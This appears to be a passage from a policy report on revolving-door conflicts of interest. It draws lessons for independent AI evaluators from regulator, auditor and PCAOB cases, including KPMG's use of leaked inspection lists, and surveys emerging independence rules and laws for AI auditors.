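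In the quarter after a firm hired a former regulator, firm-specific movement in its share price fell by about 7.5% of its average level. The firm also reduced its debt relative to its assets. The effects were mostly stronger for hires from agencies that supervise banks' safety than from agencies that police markets. They were absent when the new executive came from an agency that did not regulate the firm. If firms were hiring former regulators for protection from punishment, they would have less reason to become safer.

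A firm might hire a former bank supervisor because it has already decided to become more cautious, so the recruit may not have caused the greater caution. Shive and Forster found little evidence of lighter enforcement or lower fines in the two years before and after a hire. But they could see only public enforcement, and they concluded that any exchange of favours was "not flagrant".

### Cancer-drug reviewers at the FDA

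The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines. In a 2016 research letter in the *BMJ*, Bien and Prasad traced the careers of 55 FDA staff who reviewed drugs for cancer and blood diseases between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 (about 58%) later worked or consulted for drug companies.

The 58% figure shows that an industry job was a realistic prospect for a reviewer, but the study did not compare reviewers' decisions, so it cannot establish whether that prospect led any of them to approve a drug. The figure could be the same if companies hired the reviewers who had found the most problems in their applications, or hired cancer specialists regardless of their decisions. Many cancer specialists who leave the FDA would consider industry anyway, since few other employers need people who know how to run and judge drug trials.

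A study like the one on patents would need data on which reviewer handled each drug, what the reviewer recommended, and where the reviewer later worked. It could then compare reviewers' recommendations on a future employer's drugs with their other recommendations and with colleagues' recommendations on that company's drugs.

This is hard to study in drug review because each reviewer handles far fewer applications than a patent examiner, and the FDA assigns applications by medical expertise rather than at random. Reviewers also work in teams, and a senior official makes the final decision. The FDA publishes its reviews of drugs it approves, but it long kept its reasons for rejecting drugs confidential. Comparing approval rates would also miss a reviewer who asked for fewer trials or accepted a vaguer warning on the label.

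### Officials who stay just below the pay threshold

Kalmenovitz and colleagues studied officials who were still in government, which avoids some of the problems of working backwards from a later job. They used the one-year contact ban in 18 U.S.C. 207 (see section 3). The ban depends mainly on pay, and in 2021 it applied to officials with a basic salary of $172,400 or more. An official who wants to keep a lucrative lobbying career open can avoid the ban by earning slightly less than the threshold.

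The study used almost 22 million annual pay records from 2004 to 2021 to estimate how many people would have earned each salary without the threshold. It fitted a smooth curve to the number of people at salaries further from the threshold. The number of extra people just below the threshold, compared with the curve, should match the number missing just above it.

In 33 of the 166 agencies studied, a significant number of people clustered just below the threshold. There, about 49% of the officials who would otherwise have earned slightly more than the threshold seem to have held their pay down, giving up about $6,400 a year on average. The study gives this as 7.4% of the average salary, but it is less than 4% of the 2021 threshold, so the sacrifice was fairly small for these well-paid officials.

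SEC staff were exempt from the ban until 2013, and their pay clustered below the threshold only after the exemption ended. An unrelated feature of federal pay is therefore unlikely to explain the clustering. SEC lawyers who were already above the threshold when they became subject to the ban also became more active in enforcement, which suggests that the hope of an outside job had previously made them more lenient.

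deHaan and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion about the same agency, but the two studies measured different things. Theirs looked at how hard lawyers pressed a case after filing charges. Kalmenovitz and colleagues looked at the amount of enforcement, which also depends on which cases the lawyers bring. SEC lawyers could bring fewer cases while pursuing those few vigorously. The studies also covered different years and different groups of lawyers.

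The comparison between agencies is weaker than the SEC evidence. Agencies with salary clustering issued 8.9 fewer rules, which might mean they were lenient towards industry or avoided pointless rules. They were also more independent and attracted more lobbying, and either could affect how many rules they issued. The same salary threshold also triggers a one-year ban on working for foreign governments and parties, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two bans.

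Kalmenovitz and colleagues used a mathematical model to predict the effect of changing the contact ban. Extending it to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5% and the supply of recruits by 0.13%. Abolishing it would increase leniency by 1.7% and the supply of recruits by 0.2%. The effects are small partly because officials can avoid the ban by staying below the threshold. The estimates depend on the version of the model. *Closing the Revolving Door*, a summary of the same research from Drexel's LeBow business school, says abolition would increase leniency by almost 3% and the supply of recruits by 0.07%.

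Congressional staff, who are covered by a different law, also seem to have responded to a pay threshold by staying below it. That law, passed in 2007, stopped staff who earned at least 75% of a member's salary from lobbying their former employers in Congress for a year after leaving. Wirsching found in *Sorting for K Street* that staff salaries then began to cluster below that level.

### Why the results differ

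The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. The patent study compares how one examiner treats different firms, while the main SEC study compares lawyers with one another. An official who is strict in general but lenient toward a future employer will look lenient by the patent study's method and strict by the SEC study's.

Suppose an official rejects 5 percentage points more applications than her colleagues do from most companies, but 3 points fewer from the company she hopes to join. If that company supplies 10% of her cases, her overall rejection rate is 4.2 points higher than her colleagues' (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 3). Researchers who compared only overall rates would conclude that the hope of a job had made her tougher.

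The patent study and Kempf's work both fit this pattern, which may also help explain why Duchin and colleagues found that senior officials who move between government and industry issue more enforcement actions than those who do not. Kalmenovitz worked on both that study and the one on the pay threshold, which found signs of leniency. The two findings are compatible, because people who care about their careers may work harder in general and still hold back when being strict would lose them a job.

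The officials' circumstances matter too:

| Official | What one person can influence | Who sees it | Who hires leavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiner | Almost the whole decision | The filing firm, but few others | Law firms that file applications |
| Credit analyst | A rating that colleagues also discuss | Investors and rival agencies | Rated companies and banks |
| SEC trial lawyer | How hard to press a case | Courts, the press and opposing lawyers | Law firms that defend companies |
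| AI evaluator | Which tests to run and how long to persist | The lab, and sometimes the public | The labs |

**Discretion** lets an official be lenient. A patent examiner can approve a doubtful application almost alone. SEC lawyers have more freedom when deciding whether to investigate than they do in court, where a judge and the press are watching.

An official's incentives depend partly on who can see the decision. A lenient official risks embarrassment if the public can see it, while a strict one can build a reputation. If only the company can see it, the official can please a future employer at little risk. The patent office is close to this second case, since the law firm knows who approved its application and hardly anyone else ever looks.

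**The employer's needs** determine what it rewards. A law firm that defends clients in court needs good litigators, and a regulator's lawyer shows she is one by winning large penalties. Other employers want connections. *How Firms, Bureaucrats, and Ministries Benefit from the Revolving Door* (2026), a study of Japan's former civil servants, found that high-ranking officials from elite economic ministries were more likely to join companies, which then gained from the appointments. An official wanted for her connections has less to gain from a record of strictness.

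These differences make it risky to apply one industry's result to another. The CLS Blue Sky Blog makes the same point by contrasting research on patent examiners with research on the heads of SEC divisions, where the worry is cultural bias rather than favours.

### Applying the findings to AI evaluators

AI evaluators have a great deal of discretion, mostly over how hard they look. A tester who tries to break a model's safeguards might stop after two days or continue for two weeks, and might try familiar attacks or invent new ones. In either case, the tester could report finding no serious weakness. This choice of effort is more like the SEC's unpublished choice of cases than a patent decision, so someone could read every published report and still miss leniency.

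The lab can usually see more of the testers' work than the public can. It may know the testers by name, talk to them during the work and receive findings that are never published. Since CAISI stopped publishing its assessments, its testers have been in roughly the same position as patent examiners, whose work is visible to a future employer but not to the public.

It is less clear what the labs reward. As section 1 suggested, a lab may prefer to hire the tester who found the worst flaw in its model. But that tester can also please the lab by describing the flaw mildly in public, in which case the theories about skill and leniency would both be true of the same report. To detect this, a researcher would have to compare what the tester told the lab with the public report.

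Evaluators such as CAISI and METR have no legal power, so a favour from them is worth less than one from a patent examiner, who can grant enforceable rights. A mild report only improves a lab's reputation. But without legal power, evaluators also depend on the labs' goodwill, whereas an applicant for an American patent has to deal with the patent office. Comparing individual testers would not reveal whether a team's managers tone down its reports to preserve access.

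The small number of employers makes leniency harder to detect in frontier-model testing. The patent study could compare an examiner's treatment of likely employers with her treatment of hundreds of unlikely ones. A tester who wants a lab job may see nearly every company whose models she tests as a possible employer. If she is slightly lenient towards all of them, none will seem to get special treatment. Examiners' leniency towards firms near their eventual employers makes this a realistic concern.

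Models from companies that the tester would never join might provide a comparison. An American tester is unlikely to move to a Chinese developer, for example. But that developer may have given her no help, her government may want a critical finding, and she may be able to download the model and test it for longer. Any of these could make her findings differ, regardless of her career prospects.

There are also too few evaluations. If a researcher compares two equal groups of yes-or-no decisions, the usual formula for the number needed in each group is:

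*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the approval rates in the two groups. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a rise from 63% to 71.5%, about the size of the effect in the patent study, a researcher would need about 475 decisions in each group, and more in practice because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. By comparison, METR's website lists 22 risk assessments in total.

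The credit-rating design would be easier to adapt, because two evaluators sometimes test the same model. A researcher would compare how many flaws UK AISI and CAISI each found, and look for a change in the gap over the months before a CAISI tester joined the lab that built the model. A steady gap would not matter, even if UK AISI always found more flaws because it has more staff. Counts of flaws, or of the hours spent looking for them, would also provide more information than a single verdict per model. The testing bodies would have to start keeping these records now, because nobody knows yet which testers will leave.

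The research on the pay threshold has little direct bearing on junior testers. Kalmenovitz and colleagues note that the highest basic salary on the main federal pay scale is $23,000 to $29,000 below the threshold, so a tester on that scale would never trigger the one-year ban and would have no reason to turn down a pay rise to avoid it. A rule based on which company's models someone had tested would be harder to avoid than one based on salary.

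Both credit-rating studies found leniency shortly before analysts moved to companies they rated, which suggests a more limited precaution. Section 208 already requires federal testers to stand aside once they are negotiating for a job at a lab, and evaluation nonprofits could adopt the same rule. Any testing body could also have a colleague repeat some of the tester's recent work on that lab's models, in case the leniency began before the job talks.

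## Auditors who join their clients: Enron, KPMG and the one-year rule

Financial auditing is the established industry that most resembles the work of an evaluation nonprofit. A private audit firm examines a company's accounts and tells outsiders whether they can rely on them. It depends on the company for records and explanations, and it trains many of the accountants who later run companies' finances. Since the collapse of the energy company Enron, American law has made some auditors wait at least a year before taking senior finance jobs at a client. The rule is meant to prevent lenient audits and does little to stop people from taking secrets to a new employer, as a later case at the accounting firm KPMG illustrates.

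### How close the parallel is

Auditors depend more on their clients for money than AI evaluators do, but less for access. Companies choose and pay their auditors, whereas METR takes no payment from labs for its risk assessments. However, the law requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to have an audit, so a company that dismisses its auditor must find another. A lab that is unhappy with METR can stop inviting it.

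*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit systems in finance, health, transport and other fields. Every system surveyed gave auditors some way to see confidential information, while outsiders who examine AI products have struggled to get it. The paper also found clear precedents for companies compromising their auditors by selecting, paying or employing them.

The US rule on auditor independence, the SEC's *§ 210.2–01* (2021), uses the same two ideas of independence as section 1. It aims to make auditors independent "both in fact and in appearance". An auditor does not count as independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the circumstances would conclude that the auditor could not be impartial. The SEC considers, among other things, whether a relationship would leave auditors checking their own work. If METR were a financial auditor, its role in developing labs'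 safety policies (section 5) might raise that question.

### Andersen's former staff at Enron

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited Enron until the company went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had hidden debts and inflated its profits, partly through partnerships it kept off its books, and Andersen had approved the accounts.

Several of Enron's finance staff had come from Andersen. Richard Causey had worked on Enron's audit there before he joined the company in 1991. He became chief accounting officer, responsible for the accounts his former firm audited, and later pleaded guilty to securities fraud. Sherron Watkins, who had also worked for Andersen, warned Enron's chairman about the accounting in August 2001 and took her concerns to a former colleague at the firm. Ties between the two companies may have made Andersen's auditors too trusting,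 but they also helped Watkins raise her concerns with Andersen.

The effect of the hires is hard to judge. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services, so the firm had reason to be lenient even without the hires. A one-year wait would have made little difference in Causey's case, because he left Andersen a decade before Enron collapsed.

In November 2000, shortly before the scandal, the SEC relaxed its rules on such moves by reducing the number of former audit-firm staff whose jobs at a client would count against the firm's independence. Congress then moved to tighten the rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Accountability*, a reform bill prompted by Enron seemed to be losing momentum until another accounting scandal emerged in late June 2002, at the telecoms company WorldCom. President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley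 Act on 30 July.

### What the one-year rule covers

Section 206 of the Act restricts the audit firm rather than the person who moves. A firm may not audit a public company if the company's chief executive, finance chief, controller or chief accounting officer, or someone in an equivalent post, worked for the firm and took part in that company's audit during the year before the current audit began. The SEC's rule, adopted in January 2003, adds detail and is broader in some respects:

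- **Posts.** It covers anyone who can influence the contents of the financial statements or the people who prepare them. This includes directors, the treasurer and the general counsel. According to the SEC's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* (2017), it can also include people at subsidiaries.
- **Auditors.** It always covers the lead partner and the concurring partner, who reviews the lead partner's work. It covers other members of the audit team if they spent more than ten hours on the company's audit or related reviews during the year in question.
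- **Exceptions.** A hire can be exempt if it results from a merger, or if an emergency makes it necessary and the company's audit committee decides that it is in investors' interests.

Some financial restrictions have no time limit. A former partner who oversees a client's accounts cannot keep capital in the audit firm or influence how it operates. The partner can draw a fixed pension from the firm, but not one that depends on its profits.

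The one-year rule treats each new audit as beginning the day after the company files its previous annual report. It counts the year back from that date, rather than from the day the auditor leaves. FindLaw's *Recent Rulemaking Activity by the Securities and Exchange Commission* explains that at least one full audit cycle must pass between the auditor's last work for the client and the new job.

Suppose a company's accounts follow the calendar year and it files its annual report every 1 March. It wants to hire a manager from its audit team as finance chief.

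| Manager's last work on the audit | Start of new job | Year the rule examines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2025 | 1 June 2025 | 2 March 2024 to 1 March 2025 | Fails |
| 15 February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 2 March 2025 to 1 March 2026 | Passes |
| 20 March 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 2 March 2025 to 1 March 2026 | Fails |

In the last case, the manager worked on the audit for about five weeks longer, which took her into a new cycle. She has to wait until 2 March 2027 unless she spent ten hours or less on the audit after 1 March 2025. The "one-year" rule can therefore mean a wait of nearly two years.

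The SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* explains that if a company hires one of its auditors sooner than the one-year rule allows, the audit firm loses its independence and cannot audit the company. The auditor can keep her new job and faces no penalty under the rule. But the company may need another firm to audit its accounts, which is expensive and slow, so both the company and the audit firm have good reason to check her dates. A company preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time may have to check further back. If its filing includes three years of audited accounts, the rule applies to all three.

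This penalty could backfire if AI evaluators adopted it while labs could still choose whether to be evaluated. A lab that disliked METR could hire one of its researchers as head of safety, and METR would then have to stop assessing that lab for a year or more. A company that did this to its auditor would still have to pay for another audit, but the lab could go without an evaluation. Keeping the new head of safety out of dealings with METR would avoid this, although it would waste some of the knowledge the lab hired them for.

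Section 206 also does little about auditors who are hoping for a job. A professional standard from 2000 covers part of that problem. Auditors must tell their firm when they discuss a job with a client, and the firm must take them off the audit and review their work. Section 7 ends with a similar suggestion for AI testers.

### Whether former auditors weaken the audit

The patent and credit-rating studies in section 7 looked for leniency before a move. In auditing, the danger may be greater after the move, because the audit team may trust a finance chief who used to be a colleague, and the finance chief may know which transactions the team usually checks.

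Researchers often look for signs of this in **accruals**, the part of a company's profit that it has recorded but not yet received in cash. Accruals are normal, but managers can use them to make profits look better because they depend on estimates, such as how many customers will pay their bills. To find the suspicious part, a researcher estimates what accruals would be normal for a company of that kind:

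Accruals ÷ assets = *a* × (1 ÷ assets) + *b* × (sales growth ÷ assets) + *c* × (fixed assets ÷ assets) + remainder

Here sales growth is the change in sales in dollars, and "assets" means the previous year's total assets, except in the term "fixed assets". The researcher estimates *a*, *b* and *c* from other companies in the same industry, and treats the difference between actual and predicted accruals as abnormal. If a company reports a profit of $14 million but its operations bring in $10 million in cash, its accruals are $4 million. If the formula predicts $3 million, the other $1 million is abnormal. It may be a sign of manipulation, or the company may have had an unusual year.

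Menon and Williams (2004) found that companies whose officers or directors had been partners in their audit firm had larger abnormal accruals and were more likely to just meet analysts' profit forecasts. Both are possible signs of manipulation. But an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that a 2005 study by Geiger and colleagues found no significant difference in such manipulation. The article also cites research suggesting that the effect depends on whether the person had been a partner or an employee and how long they had been away from the audit firm.

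Lennox (2005) found that companies whose executives had links to the audit firm received clean opinions, in which the auditor raises no serious concerns, more often than other companies. This could mean that auditors were lenient towards former colleagues, or that former auditors prepared better accounts that deserved clean opinions. A researcher could help separate these explanations by checking whether the companies with links to their auditors later had to correct their accounts more often than others with clean opinions.

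Geiger, Lennox and North (2008) found that share prices rose when companies hired finance officers from their own audit firms, which suggests that investors expected the benefits to outweigh the harm. A company has usually watched its auditors work for years, so it knows whom it is hiring. But a rise in the share price is not evidence that the accounts improved, for the same reason that it could not settle the argument about financial regulators in section 1. It is plausible that these hires improve financial reporting, but these studies do not directly support that claim.

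A later experiment tested auditors' trust in former colleagues more directly. Iacone's *Auditor's Move to Client Company Can Erode Independence* (2018) reports that researchers at Simon Fraser University found auditors more likely to accept a client's position if its finance chief had come from their firm, even two years after the move. An experiment avoids the problem that companies with former auditors may differ from others in many ways, but auditors may behave differently when a real client and their own reputation are at stake.

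The studies do not establish that one year is the right length. Two years may be too short if the main problem is trust between former colleagues, and one year may be too long if the value of the recruit's skills outweighs the harm from that trust. For AI evaluators, it may be better to consider the person's former role. A founder of METR who joined a lab would probably have more influence over METR's remaining staff than a junior researcher who had spent six months there.

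### The inspectors who took secrets to KPMG

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms. It chooses a sample of each firm's audits and keeps the choices secret until it notifies the firm. In 2013 it found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it inspected, or 46%, up from 34% the year before. KPMG tried to improve its results partly by hiring people from the PCAOB.

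KPMG admitted the facts in the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019). Brian Sweet had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected KPMG. Shortly before he left in April 2015, he copied confidential files, including the list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year and its criteria for choosing them. He joined KPMG as a partner in May. On his first day, according to his testimony, David Middendorf, a senior partner, asked him over lunch whether the PCAOB would inspect a particular bank's audit. The next day Middendorf told him to remember who paid him, and within days Sweet had handed over the list.

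KPMG used the list to prepare its staff for inspectors' questions. It also gave the PCAOB's selection criteria to a consultant it had hired to predict future inspections. It does not seem to have altered its 2015 audit files, because it had already locked nearly all of them against editing.

Cynthia Holder, a friend of Sweet's, was still an inspections leader at the PCAOB. In May 2015, while Sweet was urging KPMG to hire her, she sent him a confidential document he had requested. In June she told him that the PCAOB had cancelled one of its planned inspections. KPMG made her an offer in July, and she joined in August.

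The most damaging leaks came from Jeffrey Wada, another PCAOB inspections leader, who never worked for KPMG. He was angry about missing a promotion, and on 28 March 2016 he phoned Holder and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients whose audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG had already signed off these audits, but its rules gave staff 45 days to finish assembling the files. Sweet, Holder and others used that time to review the files of seven banks on the list and suggest changes. To hide the reason, a partner told colleagues that the work was part of a routine review of 35 banks.

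That year the PCAOB did not criticize how KPMG checked banks' general allowances for bad loans, long a weak point in the firm's audits. It gave special praise to two of the audits that Sweet had reviewed. After learning of the leak, it inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks as replacements and found deficiencies in this area in six. The leak may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups contained different banks and inspectors may have looked harder after the scandal. But the difference closely matches the pattern predicted in section 1 for leaked information, in which a company does well on the tests it knew about and worse on new ones.

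In February 2017 Wada passed on what appeared to be that year's final list of 47 audits. Middendorf said it was "too good not to use". Sweet then warned some of the partners in charge of those audits, and one of them became suspicious. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which reported the matter to the PCAOB before anyone had changed the files.

### The penalty and the collapse of the convictions

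KPMG agreed in June 2019 to pay a $50 million civil penalty, according to Debevoise's *KPMG Agrees to $50 Million Settlement for Using Stolen PCAOB Data* (2019). The penalty also covered a separate scandal in which auditors shared answers to internal training exams, so it does not show what penalty the SEC thought the leaks alone deserved. KPMG now locks its electronic audit files within two business days instead of 45.

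Three years later, the PCAOB (2022) fined Scott Marcello, KPMG's former head of audit, $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved. It was the largest fine the board had ever imposed on an individual in a settled case.

In the criminal case, a jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud in 2019, on the theory that the inspection lists were the PCAOB's property. In 2022, the federal appeals court in New York ruled in another case that advance knowledge of a planned government regulation was not property under the fraud laws. Prosecutors then conceded that the same reasoning defeated their case. Law360's *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec* quotes the prosecutors' explanation that the information had value only in the "exercise of regulatory power".

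On 5 December 2023 the appeals court sent the case back so that the trial court could dismiss it, the Auditor Liability Bulletin's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023) reports. The remand covered only Middendorf and Wada, not former colleagues who had pleaded guilty, and it left the SEC's order and KPMG's admissions in place. Wada's lawyer said his client had committed no crime, but the court did not rule on whether the leaks had happened.

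The outcome could matter for government AI testing. If a CAISI official leaked an unpublished test to a lab, prosecutors might struggle to treat the test as property, because its main value also lies in checking companies. A lab's secret training methods have commercial value, so they are more clearly property. The law may therefore protect labs' secrets better than tests meant to keep the public safe, although other laws and employment contracts could still apply to a leak.

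### Why a waiting period does not stop leaks

Section 206 covers auditors who join the companies they audit. Sweet and Holder were inspectors who joined an audit firm, so it did not apply to them. The criminal statutes in sections 2 and 3 did not cover them either, because the PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation and its staff are not federal employees. Evaluation nonprofits are in a similar position, so they need rules of their own.

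A one-year wait might have prevented part of the harm. Sweet's list of 2015 inspections would have been useless by May 2016, though the selection criteria would have stayed useful for longer. But he could still have sent KPMG the list during that year, because the wait would only have barred him from taking a job there. Holder leaked information before she moved, while she was hoping for an offer, and Wada leaked it without moving.

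A cooling-off period can delay a reward for leniency, but it helps against leaks only if the person keeps the information secret until starting the new job and it is out of date by then. Limiting people's access as soon as they begin job talks would be a better precaution. That might have stopped Holder from sending documents about KPMG while the firm was considering her application. It would not have stopped Wada, because that would have required a reason for him to be loyal or a strong chance of getting caught.

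KPMG could have hired Sweet without doing anything wrong. A former inspector can teach auditors which mistakes inspectors commonly find, which may improve every audit the firm does. KPMG did wrong by using secret lists to improve only the audits that the PCAOB was about to check. Similarly, a former AI tester can help a lab build safeguards against whole classes of attack, which benefits the public, or tell it which questions are in the next test.

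### Unreleased tests and rival models

The closest AI equivalent of the PCAOB's list is a **private test set**, questions or tasks that evaluators keep secret so that a lab cannot prepare its model for them. Suppose a government body tests whether a model will help with biological weapons by giving it 200 dangerous requests. The model complies with 40 of them, or 20%, and the body considers anything above 15% unacceptable.

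A tester who remembers 60 of the requests then joins the lab. The lab trains its next model to refuse those 60, but the training does not affect how it responds to other requests. If the model still complies with 20% of the remaining 140, it complies with 28 in all, or 14% of the test. It passes, although it is just as dangerous as before when someone makes a new request.

The testers could detect this by writing new requests, to which the model would still respond dangerously about 20% of the time. But with 200 requests in each set, chance could produce a gap of about 7 percentage points between the old and new results at the usual 95% confidence level, so the 6-point gap would not prove a leak. With 500 requests in each set, the margin would fall below 5 points, and the same gap would exceed it. Replacing the most sensitive questions whenever someone leaves for a lab would be safer, but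 good questions about biological weapons take experts a long time to write.

A former tester could help a lab prepare for an evaluation without revealing the exact questions. If the tester remembered that colleagues usually try five kinds of attack, or that they stop after two days, the lab could concentrate on those attacks or make its safeguards hold for just long enough. Sweet's knowledge of the selection criteria was useful to KPMG in the same way, because it could help the firm predict inspections that were not on any list he had taken.

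Evaluators also learn about rival labs' models. KPMG used PCAOB information against a competitor as well as to prepare for its own inspections. In April 2016 Sweet gave confidential PCAOB comments on another firm's audit of a Spanish bank to a partner who was trying to win a different Spanish bank as a client. A tester who joined OpenAI could similarly know the weaknesses of an unreleased Anthropic model. OpenAI could use them in a sales pitch, or launch its own model earlier because it knew what Anthropic was about to release.

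Organisations can limit how much information any one person takes with them when they leave. METR's levels of confidentiality, described in section 5, already restrict who sees the most sensitive information. A testing body could also divide a test among several people so that nobody knows all of it, although small teams would find this difficult.

KPMG's change to its filing deadline suggests another safeguard. Leaked lists were useful in 2016 because staff could still edit the files. A lab could give evaluators a fixed version of its model and safety documents before it learned what they would examine. If the lab later wanted to change the model, the evaluators could test both versions and see what had improved. This would not help if the lab already knew what the test covered while it was still training the model.

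The same problem can arise among the people who check the evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body review a sample of AI evaluations, much as the PCAOB reviews audits. The sample would include randomly chosen evaluations, high-stakes ones and those that had drawn credible complaints. An evaluator worried about losing its licence would have the same reason to hire that body's staff as KPMG had to hire Sweet. Its staff would have less to leak if the body chose the random cases only after evaluators had submitted their final records.

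## New independence rules for AI auditors

Financial auditors work under detailed rules about their jobs, shares and relatives, but AI evaluators are only beginning to get rules of their own. Between December 2025 and September 2026, evaluators wrote a standard and a longer set of proposals, four American states passed laws on independent checks of AI, and members of Congress proposed two federal schemes. Most of these are more specific about money than about where an evaluator used to work or hopes to work next, and the firmest rule about people concerns the shares they hold.

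### Standards that evaluators wrote for themselves

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations of AI. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, and its first version dates from December 2025. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), evaluators under AEF-1 should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess, and refuse any reward that depends on the result.

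The standard's main rule about people, as Kalkar and colleagues report it, is that nobody should evaluate a company in which they or an immediate family member hold direct equity. An organisation can apply this rule by asking each evaluator one question, without having to decide how biased anyone is. But the rule covers only shares in the company under evaluation. An evaluator who owned Anthropic shares could still test an OpenAI model, even though a bad result for OpenAI might make those shares more valuable.

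SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks, helped write AEF-1 and has described how it applies the standard. It discloses whether it received funding for an assessment, never accepts funding that depends on its findings, and doesn't let developers control its work. It also discloses "other potential conflicts of interest", for which it has a separate policy. Only the last commitment seems likely to cover a former job or a friendship.

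Outsiders find it hard to check whether an evaluator meets such conditions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) assessed evaluation projects against AEF-1, but had to judge independence by outward signs because the contracts were secret. No regulator enforces AEF-1. Brundage and colleagues note that the Forum recommends it as a baseline for contracts between labs and evaluators. If a contract included the rule on shares, the lab could enforce it, but would have little reason to if the evaluator's shares made a lenient report more likely.

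*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, covers more kinds of ties but is less specific. It recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit and disclose any indirect conflicts, and that everyone else on the audit disclose any equity they hold. It also calls for public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry in either direction.

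The paper's main discussion of independence gives no length for these periods and describes their scope in two ways. The summary refers to moves between "industry and audit roles", which could bar a former Anthropic employee from auditing any lab for a time. A later passage refers to moves between auditing organisations and the companies they audit, which could bar the same person only from auditing Anthropic. For a small evaluator, which reading applies may matter more than how long the period lasts.

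**Direct and indirect equity.** An evaluator holds direct equity if she owns shares in the lab itself. She holds indirect equity if she owns part of a fund, or of another company, that has a stake in the lab. Suppose she has $200,000 in an index fund, 5% of the fund is in one technology company, and 5% of that company's value comes from its stake in a lab. Her indirect interest is:

$200,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = $500

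An evaluator who indirectly holds $500 of a lab's shares would lose $50 if her report cut the lab's value by 10%. A colleague with $2 million of direct shares would lose $200,000. A ban on indirect holdings would exclude almost anyone with a pension, for very little benefit. But disclosure of indirect holdings is still useful, because an evaluator who had put most of her savings into one of a lab's large investors could have much more at stake. Brundage and colleagues say that such edge cases need more detailed standards.

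Both documents are more precise about money than about careers. Brundage and colleagues cite benchmarks from other fields for an audit firm's dependence on one client, typically 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. They are unsure what figure would suit AI, and they offer no comparable figure for how long someone should wait after leaving a lab.

At least four people worked on both documents: Conrad Stosz, George Balston, Charles Foster and Michael Chen. *Frontier AI Auditing* also shares four other authors with *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. They are among the people who know most about outside evaluation, so it makes sense that they wrote the first rules, but many of them would be subject to those rules. The overlap also makes agreement among the three documents weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be.

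### Laws and bills

Several of the new laws and bills use the term independent verification organisation (IVO) for a body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. The table's information on the American measures comes from Kalkar and colleagues. A blank in the last column means their summary gives no independence requirement, though the full law or bill may contain one.

| Measure | Status in October 2026 | What it does | Independence requirement |
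|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Requires annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | Auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Lets organisations seek official designation as IVOs | "expertise, independence, and documented methods" |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 | |
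| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Sets up a pilot with up to five IVOs | |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Would create a voluntary IVO licence | Independence from the AI industry |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Would have licensed IVOs audit frontier models twice a year | |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Would require licensed IVOs to assess large frontier developers every six months | |
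| EU AI Act, Article 68 | In force | Provides for a scientific panel of independent experts | Independence from any AI provider |

Virginia is the fourth state with a new law, but HB 797 only commissions a study of whether IVOs would be useful there.

California's designation is voluntary for both evaluators and developers. SB 813 does not require developers to obtain an IVO's assessment, so a lab could presumably keep using an evaluator that had failed to qualify. The designation would still help outsiders tell designated evaluators from others. AB 1405's register could also help if the state used it to publish auditors' interests as well as their names.

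Two other measures would change the consequences of an evaluator's conflict of interest. In Connecticut, a company that passes verification can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases, so a lenient assessment could help it in court. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Evaluators could then publish damaging findings without fear of being sued, but people harmed by a model might also be unable to sue an IVO that carelessly overlooked an evaluator's shares.

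The European panel advises the European Commission's AI Office on general-purpose models and can alert it to risks. The Commission can also appoint experts from the panel to evaluate a model. Article 68 requires members to be independent of all providers of AI systems or general-purpose models, not just the company under review. Members must publicly declare their interests, and the AI Office must have procedures to manage conflicts. The article sets no waiting period for former lab employees and does not mention shares or relatives, but the Commission adopted more detailed rules for the panel in March 2025.

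### Whether "financially independent" covers shares or a former job

Of these states' new laws, only Illinois's requires labs to undergo audits, so the meaning of its two words matters most. Those two words alone do not settle whether an auditor may own shares in the lab or have worked there.

Someone who owns shares in a lab loses money when its value falls, so they are not financially independent of it in any ordinary sense. It is less clear whether the requirement applies to the audit organisation or to each person on the team. If it applies only to the organisation, a firm that owned no lab shares might qualify even if its lead auditor owned some. If it applies to each person, that auditor would have to sell the shares or leave the team.

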